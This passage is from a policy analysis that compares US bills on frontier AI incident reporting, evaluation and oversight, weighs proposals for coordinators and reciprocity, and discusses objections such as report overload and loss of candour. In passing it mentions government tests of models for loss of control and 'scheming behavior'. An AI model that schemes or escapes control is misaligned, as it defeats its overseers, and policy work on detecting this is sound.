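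Anonymity would protect a frontier developer less well than it protects a pilot, but Commerce could still publish the number of reports, the types of incident and how the government responded. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly anonymised report from January 2028, but only to Congress and the President. Moran's bill does not provide for a public summary, but it would require Commerce to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent danger.

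| Clause | Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that Commerce designates | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Trigger | Long list, including near misses | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| PRA exemption | None | None |
| Secrecy | Cites Exemption 3 | Covers auditors' assessments only |
| Privilege | Preserved | Not addressed |
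| Sharing | Commerce may share with federal agencies | State attorneys general may opt in |
| Limits on use | Broad, with a security exception | None |
| Antitrust | None | None |
| Publication | None | Yearly report to Congress and the President |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

The two bills have largely complementary strengths, so combining them would be better than passing either one alone. A combined statute could take its coverage and deadline from the FRONTIER Act, and its provisions on near misses, secrecy, privilege and limits on use from Moran's bill.

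### What researchers proposed in 2024

In 2024, AI policy researchers proposed that Congress appoint a coordinator inside the government to receive reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could do serious harm but might also help defenders. AI companies, outside researchers and others who found a dangerous capability would report it to the coordinator, which would pass important reports to working groups of agencies responsible for each kind of danger. Cybersecurity has the same arrangement. A researcher who finds a software flaw often tells a coordinator before telling the public, and the coordinator alerts the people who can fix it. If an AI developer found before release that its model could attack power grids, for example, grid defenders could use the model to find the grids' weaknesses first.

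This plan requires somebody to be responsible for acting on each report, which a bare reporting duty does not. It also lets people outside the company submit reports.

Kolt and colleagues proposed a rule of reciprocity in the same year, under which a developer would receive safety information from other developers only if it contributed its own. This gives a company a reason to report besides avoiding fines. They also thought that different agencies might receive different kinds of report, and that a recipient needs good security, technical skill, independence, and the authority to act.

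Parts of these plans now exist. The executive order of June 2026 gives selected defenders early access to powerful models, much as in the power grid example, and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse coordinates software fixes. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. But no statute has appointed a coordinator for dangerous capabilities, and no law adopts the rule of reciprocity. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic discoveries voluntarily, and no law required the agencies to warn anyone by a particular date.

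### Other bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have the government examine models directly. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could test the model against their own systems during that time. A developer that failed to provide access would have seven days to withdraw the model and comply, and could then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

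Warner's bill would produce better evidence than a written report, but only about models nearing release. Its registry would list only publicly available models, and incident reporting would be voluntary. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk, so a developer could dispute whether the bill covered it. Handing over the weights would also create a new target for thieves.

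Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would require developers to supply information, including details of a model's training and architecture, before they deploy it, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes tests for loss of control and "scheming behavior" in models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosures and tests could answer many of the official's questions about a model close to launch. But because the disclosure requirement is tied to deployment, it might never apply to a model that a company kept for its own staff.

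The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) leaves the details to a regulator, which would have a year to set transparency requirements.

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). That power would resemble the official's twenty questions more than an incident report does. Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). All these bills face the same 3 January expiry as the FRONTIER Act.

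### Objections

Critics can point to many reporting systems that collect more than anyone reads. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because they face penalties for reporting too little but rarely for reporting too much. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4 per cent of its reports.

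Such a flood is much less likely with frontier AI, since only a few companies would report. But each report could be very technical, and a vague trigger might bring in hundreds of accounts of odd behaviour. Moran's bill provides no money for staff, and the FRONTIER Act's registration fees would pay only for its registry. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It could also charge developers for supervision, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the banks it supervises.

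#### The burden on smaller companies

A small developer might have to take engineers off their work to meet a new duty that a large developer's lawyers and safety staff could handle. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer that their heaviest requirements would fall on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of them. That is a good answer for audits but a weaker one for incident reports, which every developer above the computing threshold would have to file. However, a short first notice takes very little work.

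A flat fine of $100,000 a day would be trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Moran's bill lets officials consider the seriousness of a violation and any good-faith effort to comply, but it does not list company size as a factor. Congress could instead set fines as a percentage of revenue, with a minimum for companies that have none.

#### Misuse by officials

Developers have reason to fear that an honest report will lead to a ban on their product. A part of the FRONTIER Act unrelated to reporting would reduce that risk. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to explain the order in writing, offer a prompt hearing and lift the order once the danger passed. A first order would lapse within about 45 days unless the secretary issued a final one, which a court could review. No other official, including the President, could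 restrict a model on that ground in any other way.

The protection depends on the reason the government gives, so a future secretary could avoid the procedure by citing "diversion risks", as Commerce did over Anthropic's models in June. Congress could prevent this by forbidding any agency to use a developer's report as grounds for restricting a model outside the procedure.

A coalition of advocacy groups, by contrast, argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI 2026). The groups are right that a report makes a model safer only if somebody can act on it. But officials need to know how models fail before they can write sensible standards, so Congress could pass a reporting law first without giving up on standards and audits.

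#### Less candour

A company that must report might disclose only what the law requires. It could interpret "loss of control" narrowly, have lawyers edit every account, or stop recording behaviour that might later look like a warning sign. NASA's aviation safety reporting programme gets candid reports partly because pilots choose to send them.

Aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, and pilots may report mistakes. Congress could likewise require AI developers to report a short list of events and create a protected voluntary channel for everything else. It could also require developers to keep their test logs for a fixed period, which would make it harder to avoid a report by writing nothing down.

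The voluntary channel should be outside the Commerce Department. CAISI has the technical staff, but it is part of Commerce, which imposed the June controls, and developers might distrust it for the same reason that pilots distrusted the FAA. An Energy Department laboratory would be a better host because it has secure facilities and cannot restrict a company's exports. The laboratory's staff could remove information that identifies the company and send CAISI the technical details. For the most serious incidents, however, CAISI would need to know which developer to call.
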